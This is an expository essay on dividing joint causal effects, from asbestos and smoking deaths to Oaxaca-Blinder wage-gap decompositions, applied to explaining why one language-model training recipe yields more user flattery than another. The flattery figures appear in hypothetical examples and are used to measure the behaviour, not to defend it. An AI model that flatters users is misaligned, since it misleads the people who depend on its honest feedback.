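Asbestos and cigarette smoke both cause lung cancer, and in 1979 Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published death rates for all four combinations of the two. They followed about 17,800 insulation workers from 1967 to 1976. The comparison below is between those who had first worked with asbestos more than 20 years earlier and some 73,000 other men who had worked around dust, fumes or chemicals. A teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU) gives rounded versions of the rates.

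| Exposure | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|
| neither | 11 |
| asbestos only | 58 |
| smoking only | 123 |
| both | 602 |

Men with both exposures had a death rate of 602. If they had never smoked, their rate would have been 58, so avoiding smoking would have prevented 544 deaths, or 90%. If they had never worked with asbestos, their rate would have been 123, so avoiding asbestos would have prevented 479 deaths, or 80%. These preventable fractions add up to 170%.

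Smoking alone adds 112 deaths to the base rate of 11, asbestos alone adds 47, and the two together add a further 432. Avoiding either exposure would prevent those 432 deaths, so adding the share prevented by avoiding smoking to the share prevented by avoiding asbestos counts them twice. Avoiding both would prevent 98% of the deaths, and counting the 432 a second time adds another 72%, which brings the sum to 170%. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review, divides a 53-fold risk in the same way, with 1 from the base, 10 from smoking, 4 from asbestos and 38 from their interaction.

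If neither exposure ever protects anyone, at least 432 of the 602 deaths needed both. This is a minimum because 432 is the number of deaths that needed both exposures minus the number that either exposure alone would have caused. It makes no sense to ask which exposure did more in a death that needed both, since removing either one would have prevented it.

Unlike in a factorial experiment, nobody assigned these men to smoke or to work with asbestos, so the preventable fractions are correct only if the groups would otherwise have had similar death rates. The fractions also apply only to never having smoked, not to quitting. Insulation workers who had quit still died of lung cancer about 37 times as often as unexposed nonsmokers, compared with about 5 times for those who had never smoked. Similarly, training a finished model further on the old data may not give the same result as training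 without the new data from the start.

Later studies disagree about the size of the interaction. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a 2015 meta-analysis of 17 studies, found a much weaker one. In its cohort studies, asbestos alone multiplied the risk by 2.72, smoking alone by 6.42 and both together by 8.90. At these rates, avoiding smoking would prevent 69% of the deaths among men with both exposures, and avoiding asbestos would prevent 28%. These shares add up to 97%, but avoiding both exposures would prevent only 89%, so some deaths are counted twice even though the sum is below 100%. The sum should therefore be compared with what removing both causes would prevent, not with 100%. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* found a stronger interaction in men, with a joint effect that was more than additive and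 consistent with the two risks multiplying, as they nearly did in the 1979 data.

Preventable fractions can also add up to too little. In another of Sober's examples, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes had not. Taking away only one man's gun would not have saved Moriarty, so both preventable fractions are zero, although taking away both guns would have saved him. Similarly, if either of two batches of training data were enough to make a model flatter its users, removing only one would not stop the flattery, and each batch could appear to have no effect.

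### Five ways to divide the same deaths

Avoiding both exposures would have prevented 591 of the 602 deaths. Each rule below divides all 591 between the two causes, using the same four rates.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Add smoking first, then asbestos | 19% | 81% |
| Add asbestos first, then smoking | 92% | 8% |
| Split the joint effect equally | 55% | 45% |
| Split the joint effect in proportion to the separate effects | 70% | 30% |
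| Compare the rates as ratios and split what is left equally | 59% | 41% |

The ratio rule has the best claim to be more than a convention. Smoking alone multiplied the death rate by 10.85 and asbestos alone by 5.17. If the two had acted independently on this scale, together they would have multiplied it by 56, and the actual figure was 53. Because the interaction is so small, smoking's share is 59% or 60%, depending on which cause is counted first.

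But 59% is hard to treat as the true share of the deaths, because it is a share of the logarithm of a ratio, not of a number of deaths, which is what a health service counts. Multiplying the separate risks also fits other data less well. In the meta-analysis, it gives 17.5, about twice the joint risk of 8.90. A known mechanism would be a better reason to use ratios, for example if each exposure independently multiplied the chance of a different step toward cancer. Physicists have that kind of reason for adding forces.

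Even so, people sometimes need shares. A compensation fund that charges an employer and a cigarette maker for the same deaths has to decide how much each pays. Strassfeld's *Causal Comparisons* examines the different things people mean when they call one cause more important than another, and whether comparing causes could be a way to divide legal responsibility. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* (2010) proposes basing partial responsibility for an outcome on partial causal contribution.

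However, if the size of a contribution depends on a rule for dividing joint effects, it can't justify that rule. The justification has to come from something else, such as fairness or who knew about the danger. The conditions behind the Shapley value are reasons of this kind. They describe what an acceptable division looks like, and a company could reasonably use them to divide a bonus between its data team and its reward team, as long as it announced the rule first.

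For some purposes, shares that add up to 100% are the wrong goal. A regulator who wants to give each party a reason to prevent every death it can would charge one party for 544 deaths and the other for 479, because those are the numbers each could have prevented. The charges would then total 1,023 deaths, although only 602 people died.

### Effects relative to a named alternative

A common reply to Lewontin is that individual effects can be perfectly factual even if shares are not. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

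E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the outcome, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is a named alternative, and W is the background, which stays the same. Applied to a training recipe, this is the effect of switching one factor while holding the others at a reference recipe.

Northcott thinks analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring causal strength, and not only because of interactions. In his example, a farmer grows equal numbers of three breeds of plant with three fertilizers, and the effects simply add. Analysis of variance gives fertilizer a score of 5,400 and breed a score of 150. But suppose the farmer can afford either to give the best fertilizer to 40% of the plants instead of a third, or to switch every plant to the best breed. Breed is then the better choice, because it would add 5 units of height on average and fertilizer only 3. If the same money would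 instead put half the plants on the best fertilizer or switch two thirds of them to the best breed, fertilizer is the better choice, adding 7.5 units compared with 2.5 for breed.

Lewontin still saw a small role for analysis of variance in predicting how fast selection can change a population and in reconstructing past selection. Even for those purposes, he thought it needed a finer breakdown of the genetic variance.

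Northcott thinks the same formula covers particles and plants, so he also rejects Sober's conclusion that different sciences need different accounts of causal responsibility. A plant 145 cm tall would have no height without genes or without a livable environment, so the formula gives each a strength of 145 cm. He sees no paradox in this, since the two together also have a strength of 145 cm. In *Comparing apples with oranges*, he calls such comparisons "trivial rather than meaningless".

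That is a good defense of effects, but it doesn't show that interacting causes have shares. Two strengths of 145 cm can't be shares of one 145 cm plant because they add up to more than its height, just as preventable fractions of 90% and 80% can't be shares of the same deaths. Northcott accepts that there is "no single canonical apportionment" of a plant's height.

### What is left of the questions about a gap

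Someone explaining a gap between two recipes has fewer choices to make than the farmer, because recipe A already provides the alternative for every factor. They only have to choose the background, meaning how the other factors are set. If the factors don't interact on the scale of interest, the background doesn't affect the shares, which are then as factual as those of gravity and electricity.

Reverting one factor has a definite effect even when factors interact. Putting the old data back into recipe B removes 17 points of flattery, whether or not the interacting factors have shares. The new data's 9-point average effect also accurately describes the four combinations it covers, but Lewontin's warning applies when a team uses that average to predict the data's effect in any other recipe.

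No single percentage of the 24 points can be attributed to the new data. Measured from recipe A, 16 of those points appear only when factors combine. More training runs would measure these 16 points more precisely but would not show how to divide them among the factors. Percentages of variance have the same problem and also depend on the settings tested.

Factors can sometimes be ranked even when their percentage shares depend on the rule for dividing joint effects. With the short reinforcement learning run, the new reward alone gives 16% flattery and the new data alone gives 12%. With the longer run, the figures are 17% and 13%. The reward comes out ahead in both cases, so any rule that treats the factors alike and gives more credit for larger effects must rank it above the data. The data likewise ranks above the length of reinforcement learning, by 12% to 10% under the old reward and 30%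 to 17% under the new one. The developer can therefore report that the reward mattered most and the length least without choosing how to divide the joint effects. If the data had come out ahead of the reward with the longer run, the ranking of those two factors would also have depended on the rule.

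## How economists split a wage gap

Economists face a similar problem when they try to explain why one group of workers earns more than another. Men may earn more than women because they have more experience, or because employers pay them more for each year of it. The first factor is workers' characteristics, and the second is their pay rates. Women's characteristics and pay rates are like the settings in recipe A, and men's are like those in recipe B. The standard method, the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, fits a wage equation for each group and calculates what one group would earn with the other's characteristics or pay rates.

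### Four average wages

In an invented example, men average 12 years of experience and earn 1.00 an hour more for each year. Women average 10 years and earn 0.80 an hour more for each year. Both start from a base of 10 an hour, so the average wages are 22 for men and 18 for women. The two wage equations also give the average wage for men's experience paid at women's rate and for women's experience paid at men's rate.

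| | Women's pay rates | Men's pay rates |
|---|---|---|
| Women's experience (10 years) | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Men's experience (12 years) | 19.6 | 22.0 |

There are two ways to get from 18 to 22. Changing experience first adds 1.6, and then changing pay rates adds 2.4. Changing pay rates first adds 2.0, and then changing experience adds another 2.0. Economists call the part due to experience "explained" and the part due to pay rates "unexplained", so the explained part is 40% of the gap in the first order and 50% in the second.

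Economists usually call this choosing a reference group, and it is equivalent to choosing the order in a sequential decomposition. Switching the pay rates first values men's two extra years of experience at men's rates, while switching experience first values them at women's rates. Averaging the two orders gives 1.8 explained and 2.2 unexplained, which is the Shapley split for two factors.

The choice of reference group matters more when the two groups' pay rates differ more. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* gives an example in which a year of education is worth $2 to a man and $1 to a woman, and men average 14 years to women's 12. The difference in education explains $4 of the $16 gap at men's rates but only $2 at women's. In a US comparison from the same article, men earned about 26% more than women, and the unexplained part of the gap was close to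 zero with one reference group and much larger with the other.

The term "reference group" can also mislead. IZA World of Labor calls men the reference group when it values the difference in education at women's pay rates, while many economists use the same label when they value it at men's rates. It is safer to state whose pay rates the calculation uses.

The 19.6 and the 20.0 are calculated from the wage equations, not observed. A team comparing training recipes can often train the missing combinations and measure them. Fortin, Lemieux and Firpo (2010), in *Decomposition Methods in Economics*, also point out the difficulty that changing one group's pay could change the other's. For example, abolishing unions would probably affect the wages of non-union workers too. Training a hybrid model does not change the two finished models.

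### The twofold and threefold formulas

Let m stand for men and f for women. For each group, Ȳ is the average wage, X̄ is the list of average characteristics, and b is the list of pay rates for those characteristics. Each X̄ starts with a 1, and each b starts with the base wage. X̄b means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For men in the example, X̄ is (1, 12) and b is (10, 1.00), so X̄b is 10 + 12 = 22.

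Economists usually estimate b by ordinary least squares, which picks the pay rates that minimize the squared errors in predicting individual wages. With a base wage in the equation, the errors average out to zero within each group. The average wage is therefore exactly X̄b, and the gap is

Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = X̄_m b_m − X̄_f b_f.

Adding and subtracting X̄_f b_m, which is what women would earn at men's rates, gives the twofold decomposition:

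Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) b_m + X̄_f (b_m − b_f).

The first term is the explained part and the second is the unexplained part, here 2.0 and 2.0. Adding and subtracting X̄_m b_f instead, which is what men would earn at women's rates, gives the other version:

Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) b_f + X̄_m (b_m − b_f),

or 1.6 and 2.4.

The threefold decomposition measures both changes from the women's side and keeps their interaction separate. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, writes it in this form:

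Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) b_f + X̄_f (b_m − b_f) + (X̄_m − X̄_f)(b_m − b_f).

The first term, 1.6, is what women would gain if they had men's experience but kept their own pay rates. The second, 2.0, is what they would gain if they had men's pay rates but kept their own experience. The third, 0.4, is the interaction, which is the two extra years times the extra 0.20 for each year. These three terms are the dividends we used to build the Shapley value.

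The two twofold decompositions differ only in where they put this 0.4 interaction. Using men's rates adds it to the explained part, using women's rates adds it to the unexplained part, and the Shapley split adds half to each. Measuring the changes from the men's side gives 2.0, 2.4 and an interaction of −0.4, so a threefold decomposition also depends on which group it starts from.

In the example, a woman with 10 years of experience earns 2.0 less than a man with the same experience, and at 12 years the gap is 2.4, which is 0.4 larger. *On the Decomposition of Wage Differentials* (Cotton, 1988) reports that an earlier economist, Masters, interpreted the interaction in a similar way in a study of Black and white workers, as a measure of how much more discrimination affects Black workers with above-average skills. That is a reasonable description of the 0.4, but it doesn't settle whether to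 count the 0.4 as explained.

Cotton's data show why such interactions arise. In 1980 census data from 11 US states, white men had about a year and a half more schooling than Black men, and their wages rose considerably more with each additional year. The extra schooling therefore explains more of the wage gap when each year is valued at white men's wage gain than at Black men's.

Most studies use the logarithm of the wage, which turns the gap into a ratio. Men in the example earn 1.222 times as much as women. At men's rates, this ratio is 1.10 for experience times 1.111 for pay rates, and at women's rates it is 1.089 times 1.122. Experience explains 47% of the log gap in the first case and 42% in the second, so the choice of reference rates affects the explained share less than it does when the wages themselves are used.

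### Kitagawa's rates and Oaxaca's regressions

The oldest version of the method needs no regression. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) traces it to a 1955 paper by Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer who wanted to compare rates, such as the death rates of two populations. One population may have a higher death rate because it is older, or because its death rate is higher at every age.

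The same calculation works for the behavior of a model in use. Suppose 20% of prompts to an old model ask for feedback on the user's work, and the model flatters the user in 40% of its answers to those prompts and 5% of its other answers. Its overall flattery rate is then 12%. If 40% of prompts to the new model ask for feedback, and the two flattery rates are 60% and 10%, its overall rate is 30%.

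Kitagawa's formula multiplies each change in the mix of prompts by the average of the old and new flattery rates:

50 × 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.20 = 8.5 points.

It then multiplies each change in a flattery rate by the average of the old and new shares of prompts:

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points.

Almost half of the 18-point increase therefore comes from users asking for more feedback, and changes in training can directly explain only the rest. Testing both models on the same prompts would remove the part that comes from users' requests. If we used only the old flattery rates, we would attribute 7 points to the mix of prompts, and if we used only the new rates, we would attribute 10. Kitagawa's rule takes the simple average, which makes it the same as the two-factor Shapley split.

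Kitagawa also described a version with a separate interaction term. But her method needs categories, and years of experience are more naturally a number. The economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca each solved this in 1973 by using regressions, Oaxaca in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*. Neither knew of Kitagawa's work.

Oaxaca and Sierminska show that Kitagawa's method is a special case of the Oaxaca-Blinder method. The two give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, all the characteristics are categories, and the regression is linear and uses the same weights. Oaxaca and Sierminska are skeptical of the recent habit of putting all three names on the method, which they found in 717 works by September 2024, more than 600 of them from after 2020. The combined name obscures the fact that the Oaxaca-Blinder method is more general, but it credits Kitagawa, who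 published the basic idea 18 years earlier.

### Which pay rates to use as the reference

Many economists were interested in the unexplained part as a possible measure of discrimination, so they wanted to value the difference in characteristics at the pay rates that would exist without discrimination. Nobody can observe those rates, so economists have proposed several substitutes. The table applies them to the example, assuming that 60% of workers are men and that experience has a standard deviation of 2 years within each group.

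| Reference | Pay per year of experience | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rates | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Men's rates | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Simple average | 0.90 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.92 | 1.84 | 2.16 |
| Pooled regression | 1.13 | 2.26 | 1.74 |

Using men's rates makes sense if discrimination lowers women's pay without affecting men's, while using women's rates makes sense if employers pay women the competitive wage and overpay men. According to Cotton, Oaxaca calculated the split under both assumptions in 1973 and treated the two results as a range for the true answer. Some later researchers preferred the majority group's rates because ending discrimination against a small minority would probably change the majority's pay very little.

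Cotton objected to both assumptions. He wrote about race, but his argument also applies to men and women. If everyone would be paid at women's rates without discrimination, women would gain nothing from ending it, and if everyone would be paid at men's rates, men would lose nothing. Cotton thought it more realistic that discrimination undervalues one group and overvalues the other, with the first group's underpayment subsidizing the second group's overpayment.

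Whether men's rates are the right reference depends on who benefits from discrimination. They could be if employers keep what they save on women's wages. Cotton mentions Marxist economists who held a similar view about race, but for his own method he assumed that total wages would stay the same without discrimination.

A reference between the two groups' rates follows naturally from Cotton's view, but the view doesn't determine how to weight them. In 1983, Cordelia Reimers gave the two groups equal weight. Cotton considered this arbitrary and weighted each group by its share of workers, because he thought the rates without discrimination would be closer to the majority's. In his data, white men's rates got a weight of about 90%.

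An intermediate reference also divides the unexplained part in two:

X̄_m (b_m − b*) + X̄_f (b* − b_f),

where b* is the list of reference rates. With Cotton's weights, b* is 0.92 per year in the example. Men gain 12 × 0.08 = 0.96 from overpayment, and women lose 10 × 0.12 = 1.20 from underpayment.

However, Cotton's weights do not quite keep total wages the same. In the example, the average wage of all workers would fall from 20.40 to 20.30. Men are more numerous and have more experience, so cutting their rate lowers total wages by more than raising women's rate increases them.

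Pooling means fitting a single wage equation to all workers. David Neumark proposed this in 1988 on theoretical grounds, and Ronald Oaxaca and Michael Ransom used it too. In his 2009 lecture notes, *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, Oaxaca gives a practical argument for it. If discrimination ended, pay rates just afterward would probably still depend on both groups' earlier rates. Those rates could be combined in infinitely many ways, and pooling is a reasonable one because it weights each group according to its data. A pooled equation also keeps the average wage at exactly 20.40.

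### How pooling inflates the explained part

In the table, the pooled rate of 1.13 is higher than either group's own rate. Experience explains 2.26 of the gap at the pooled rate, but at most 2.00 at either group's own rate.

The cause is a bias that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Men have more experience and also earn more than women with the same experience. A pooled equation that leaves out sex attributes some of the second difference to the first. Jann derives the size of the error for the case where sex shifts the wage by a fixed amount:

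pooled rate = γ + δ × Cov(Z, F) / Var(Z).

γ is the true pay per year of experience, and δ is the difference in pay between a woman and a man with the same experience. Z is experience, F is 1 for women and 0 for men, Cov is the covariance (how far two quantities vary together), and Var is the variance. When women have less experience than men and earn less than men with the same experience, δ and the covariance are both negative, so their product is positive and the pooled rate is too high.

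For the example, a single rate that allows for the difference between men and women is 0.92 per year, and women then earn 2.16 less at the same experience. The covariance is −0.48 and the variance of experience is 4.96, so the pooled rate is

0.92 + 2.16 × 0.48 / 4.96 = 1.13.

This raises the explained part from 1.84 to 2.26. As Jann puts it, sex itself then explains part of the difference between men and women.

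Jann recommends keeping the pooled regression but adding a variable for the group. In this example, that restores the rate of 0.92 per year, which equals Cotton's because experience varies equally within each group. The correction seems clearly right for separating differences in characteristics from differences in pay between men and women with the same characteristics. The same bias could affect a comparison of many language models from two developers if one developer's models had both more training data and other advantages that the regression left out.

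A third set of rates is less necessary when explaining the gap between two training recipes. The goal is to explain how two existing models came to differ, and a third set would describe how a model would behave under a recipe that neither developer used. The remaining options are the two orders, their average, and splits that report the interaction separately.

### The gender gap in the United States

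The best-known application to recent US data is *The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017). It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running household survey, to compare the hourly wages of full-time workers between 1980 and 2010. Over that period, women's average wage rose from about 62% to about 79% of men's. The gap fell from 47.7 to 23.1 log points, where one log point is a difference of about 1%.

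Blau and Kahn valued the differences in characteristics at men's pay rates. The table gives each part as a percentage of that year's gap.

| Part of the gap | 1980 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 21% | 14% |
| Occupation | 11% | 33% |
| Industry | 10% | 18% |
| Education, race, region and union coverage | 10% | −3% |
| Total explained | 52% | 62% |
| Unexplained | 48% | 38% |

Occupation was the largest contributor in 2010, followed by industry, and together they accounted for about half of the gap. Experience had been the largest in 1980, but by 2010 women had closed much of the difference in experience. The last group of characteristics has a negative share in 2010 mainly because women had overtaken men in education. At men's pay rates, women's education alone would have given them slightly higher wages than men.

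Changes in these percentages are easy to misread because the gap itself halved. Industry's share rose from 10% to 18%, but its contribution fell slightly, from 4.6 to 4.1 log points. Occupation's contribution grew from 5.1 to 7.6 log points. The unexplained part fell by more than half, from 23.1 to 8.8 log points, although its share fell only from 48% to 38%.

The results also depend heavily on which characteristics the wage equation includes. With only education, experience, race and region, the explained part in 2010 was about 15% of the gap. Adding occupation, industry and union coverage raised it to 62%. The people and wages were the same in both calculations, so "unexplained" means unexplained by a particular list of characteristics. Even the larger explained part is an accounting result and does not by itself establish what caused the gap.

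Blau and Kahn also found that the gap closed much more slowly among the highest earners than among middle or low earners. By 2010 it was noticeably larger at the top, which a decomposition of the average gap cannot show.

### Uncertainty and the choice of measure

The parts of a wage gap are estimates, but Jann found in 2008 that most studies reported them without any measure of uncertainty. Both the pay rates and the average characteristics vary from sample to sample. Treating the averages as exact makes the explained part in particular look more precise than it is.

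*The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition in Stata* (Jann, 2024) compares private-sector and public-sector workers in Germany, using 2015 survey data on 5,458 people. Public-sector workers earned 13.4 log points more on average. At private-sector pay rates, differences in education and experience explained 12.6 of these, leaving 0.8 unexplained. The 95% confidence interval for the unexplained part runs from −3.7 to 5.2 log points, so the data are consistent with no unexplained advantage for public-sector workers, but also with one that makes up more than a third of the gap.

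Jann also applied the method to inequality within each sector, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. The coefficient was 0.278 in the private sector and 0.221 in the public sector, a gap of 0.057. Differences in education and experience contributed −0.009, and differences in how the sectors pay contributed 0.066. Education and experience therefore explained none of the difference in inequality, although they explained almost all of the difference in average wages.

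## What wage-gap research learned about its limits

Since the 1970s, economists have found several ways a wage decomposition can mislead or produce a meaningless number. Some of these problems also affect comparisons of training recipes, but others mostly disappear because a team can retrain a model.

### Adding controls one at a time

Many researchers fit one wage equation for everybody, with a variable for sex, instead of separate equations for men and women. They start with sex alone, which gives the raw gap, and then add controls (other characteristics that might explain the gap) one at a time. Gelbach (2016) points out in *When Do Covariates Matter?* that when the controls are correlated with each other, how much the gap shrinks at each step depends on the order in which they are added. The change at each step therefore may not reflect that control's contribution.

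PyFixest's *How much do Covariates Matter?*, a guide to a statistics package, gives an example with 4,165 observations from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, in which men earned 47.4 log points more than women. Adding ethnicity as the first control reduces the gap by 3.8 log points, while adding it after five other controls reduces it by 2.2. Education makes no difference when added first, but widens the gap by 1.4 log points when added right after ethnicity.

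Suppose that men earn, on average, 4 an hour more than women and have 2 more years of experience and 1 more year of tenure with their current employer. For both sexes, a year of experience adds 0.60 to the hourly wage and a year of tenure adds 0.80. Within each sex, workers with one more year of either also have, on average, half a year more of the other.

If the researcher adds experience first, its pay rate includes pay for the tenure that tends to come with it. That rate is 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 1.00, so men's two extra years of experience explain 2.0 of the gap. Adding tenure then explains nothing more. If the researcher adds tenure first, its pay rate is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 1.10, so men's one extra year of tenure explains 1.1 and leaves 0.9 for experience.

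Gelbach's solution is to take every pay rate from the full equation, the one with all the controls. By the omitted-variable formula, the raw gap minus the gap with all controls is exactly

Σ (difference in the average of control k) × (pay rate for control k in the full equation).

Here that is 2 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.80 = 2.0, and each term is one control's contribution.

| Method | Experience | Tenure | Total explained |
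|---|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Tenure first | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two orders | 1.45 | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Gelbach | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Gelbach's split differs from the Shapley value because it does not average over orders. In the survey data, it attributes 3.9 of the 6.4 explained log points to experience. It attributes −1.6 to occupation because the women in the sample more often had white-collar jobs, which paid better.

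The split still depends on having the right full equation, and adding another control could change the credit given to every characteristic. The split also credits each characteristic only with its own pay rate. If experience leads to long tenure, some of the benefit of experience comes through tenure, and the 2.0 from adding experience first is the better estimate of its total effect.

When training recipes are compared, factors are correlated because of which runs were chosen. In a full factorial experiment they are uncorrelated, so the order in which an analyst adds them to a regression doesn't matter. But suppose a team has only four models, a baseline and three more made by switching first the data, then also the reward, then also the length of reinforcement learning, with flattery rates of 10, 12, 30 and 34. Comparing the three models that have the new data with the one that doesn't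 credits the data with 15.3 points, and controlling for the other two factors cuts this to 2. Gelbach's formula gives the three factors 2, 18 and 4 points, the same as the sequential decomposition for that path. The formula removes the effect of the order in which the analyst added the controls, but the credits still depend on the order in which the team built the models.

### Outcomes that do not add up

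The basic wage decomposition uses averages and a linear equation, in which one characteristic's contribution doesn't depend on the level of the others. Many outcomes don't fit such an equation. For a yes-or-no outcome, economists often use a logit model, in which effects add up in the log of the odds. The same change in income then moves the probability a lot for someone near 50% and very little for someone near 100%.

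Using a linear equation anyway can give absurd results. Fairlie (2006), in *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models*, returns to his earlier study of why Black business owners left self-employment at a higher rate than white owners. White owners had about seven times the assets. This difference in assets accounts for 114% of the gap in exit rates under a linear equation, but 11% under a logit model.

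Fairlie's method for logit models pairs Black and white people in the sample, swaps their characteristics one at a time, and records how the average predicted probability changes. He applied it to data from 2000, when 72.9% of white adults and 42.6% of Black adults in his sample had a home computer. All the characteristics together explained 15.2 points of the 30.3-point gap. When the order of the swaps was reversed, the amount explained by marital status and children fell from 2.9 points to 1.75, while the amounts explained by education and income rose slightly.

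Fairlie's solution is to repeat the calculation many times with a random order each time and average the results, which approximates the Shapley value. He developed it further in *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition* (2017).

Order also matters for measures of inequality. A common method, reweighting, gives some workers in a sample more weight and others less until the sample matches another year on one characteristic, such as the unionization rate. The researcher recalculates inequality, then does the same for the next characteristic. Fortin and colleagues give the example of a decline in unions between 1980 and 2000. If unions affect wages most in manufacturing, their decline will seem to matter more with the 1980 mix of industries than with the smaller manufacturing sector of 2000. One alternative uses regressions to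 estimate how a small shift in each characteristic would change the inequality measure. Its results don't depend on order, but they are only approximate for large shifts.

As with computer ownership, the percentage points of flattery credited to a training change depend on which other changes the team has already made, because those changes affect the starting rate. A change that doubles the odds of flattery raises a 5% rate to 9.5% but a 50% rate to 66.7%.

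### Pay rates for categories

Both the explained and the unexplained parts can be split further among individual characteristics. *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Oaxaca and Ransom, 1999) showed that the split of the unexplained part is partly arbitrary when a characteristic consists of categories. A wage equation with a base wage can't also have a separate pay rate for every category, so the researcher has to choose one category to leave out. The base wage then describes people in that category, and the other categories' pay rates are differences from it.

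Oaxaca illustrates this with the salaries of American professors. Men earned 26.6 log points more than women, of which 9.0 were unexplained. The table shows two of the contributions to those 9.0 log points.

| Category left out | Pay for degrees | Base wage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced degree | −19.3 | 21.9 | 2.6 |
| Ph.D. | −1.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

A reader might conclude from the first row that universities reward women's degrees far more than men's, and from the second that they reward the two about equally. Both rows describe the same professors, and degrees contribute 4.2 log points to the explained part in both.

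Changing which industry is left out can even change the sign of a contribution. In an example from Fortin and colleagues, differences in how industries pay men and women contribute −9.2 log points to the unexplained part of the wage gap with one industry left out and +1.4 with another.

Numerical characteristics have a similar problem if zero is not a natural starting point. In the earlier example, men and women both had a base wage of 10, and each year of experience added 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women. At men's rates, the unexplained 2.0 came entirely from pay per year. If we count experience from ten years instead of zero, the base wages become 20 and 18. The average woman's experience is now zero, so the whole 2.0 comes from the base wage.

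Oaxaca describes a fix that makes the results the same whichever category the researcher leaves out. It requires the pay rates for all categories to add up to zero, so the base wage becomes an average across categories. Fortin and colleagues think such general solutions are misguided, because the categories could equally well be weighted by size, which would give a different answer, and neither average has a simple meaning. They recommend choosing a starting point that suits the question, such as high school graduates, and accepting that some detailed splits have no economic interpretation.

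A comparison of two models can go wrong in the same way. In the example used for Kitagawa's formula, the flattery rate rose by 20 points on requests for feedback and by 5 points on other prompts, which raised the overall rate by 9.5 points. An analyst could describe this as a general rise of 5 points plus 4.5 from a tendency to flatter people who want feedback, or as a general rise of 20 points minus 10.5 from a smaller rise on other prompts. Reporting 6 points from feedback requests and 3.5 from everything else is better because it doesn't require a starting category.

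### Controls that are themselves outcomes

In Blau and Kahn's decomposition, occupation accounted for a third of the US gender wage gap in 2010. That third could include the effects of discrimination, depending on why men and women have different occupations. If employers refuse to promote women into well-paid jobs, a decomposition that controls for occupation counts the lost pay as explained. Controlling for education can have the same problem, because people who expect discrimination may make different choices about schooling.

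Fortin and colleagues explain that when sex or race affects a characteristic, controlling for that characteristic leaves only a partial effect, which excludes the part that works through the characteristic. *Causal Pitfalls in the Decomposition of Wage Gaps* (Huber, 2015) shows that conventional decompositions implicitly assume a causal model that is probably too simple. *On the Sensitivity of Wage Gap Decompositions* (Huber and Solovyeva, 2020) applies five methods to the same US survey, with different assumptions about characteristics affected by sex or race, about who has a job and about the form of the equations. The sizes of the explained and unexplained parts of the wage gap generally varied across the methods.

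Some researchers control only for characteristics settled before people started work. This keeps the effect of blocked promotions in the unexplained part of the gap, but it also puts the effect of workers' own job preferences there. Results with and without controlling for occupation measure different things, so a study should ideally report both.

Anything measured on a finished model is an outcome of its training recipe. Suppose a new reward makes answers longer, and longer answers contain more flattery. Comparing only answers of equal length would understate the reward's total effect on flattery, although it is useful for studying how the reward works.

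### What the unexplained part contains

The unexplained part of a wage gap contains every difference that the listed characteristics don't capture, including, as Fairlie notes, differences between workers that nobody measured. Researchers have sometimes called this part discrimination, but unmeasured differences can make it too large or too small to match the gap between men and women who are otherwise alike. If the unexplained part is 2.0 and men have an unmeasured advantage worth 1.5, that gap is only 0.5. If women have the advantage instead, the gap is 3.5.

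A small unexplained part doesn't prove equal treatment either. In the US data that Fortin and colleagues use, men earned 23.3 log points more than women in 2000. At men's pay rates, the listed characteristics explained all but 3.6 log points, and lifetime work experience alone explained 13.7. But discrimination may have affected how long women stayed in work. The size of the unexplained part also depends on which pay rates are used, and it was 9.2 log points with a single set of rates for both sexes.

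Better data reduce this problem but do not remove it. Even perfect data on workers would leave out people without jobs, who may differ from workers in ways that affect the comparison.

Someone outside a company may know of three changes between two of its models and have good estimates of the effects of two. The rest of the gap can't simply be credited to the third, because it also includes the effects of undisclosed changes and errors in the first two estimates. A developer can check its own list of factors by setting all of them as in recipe B and retraining. If the new model's flattery rate differs from the original recipe B model's by more than seed noise, the list is missing something, perhaps a software update.

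### Workers without a counterpart

To calculate what women would earn at men's pay rates, it helps to have data on men with similar characteristics, but often there are no such men. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Decomposing Inequalities using Machine Learning and Overcoming Common Support Issues*, cite Strittmatter and Wunsch's study of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland. The study compared people on the ten characteristics that best explained men's wages and found no comparable man for 55% of women in the private sector.

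A linear wage equation hides this problem by extrapolating. If no woman in the data has more than 20 years of experience, the equation still predicts a wage for a woman with 30 years by extending the line. The prediction may be reasonable, but no data support it.

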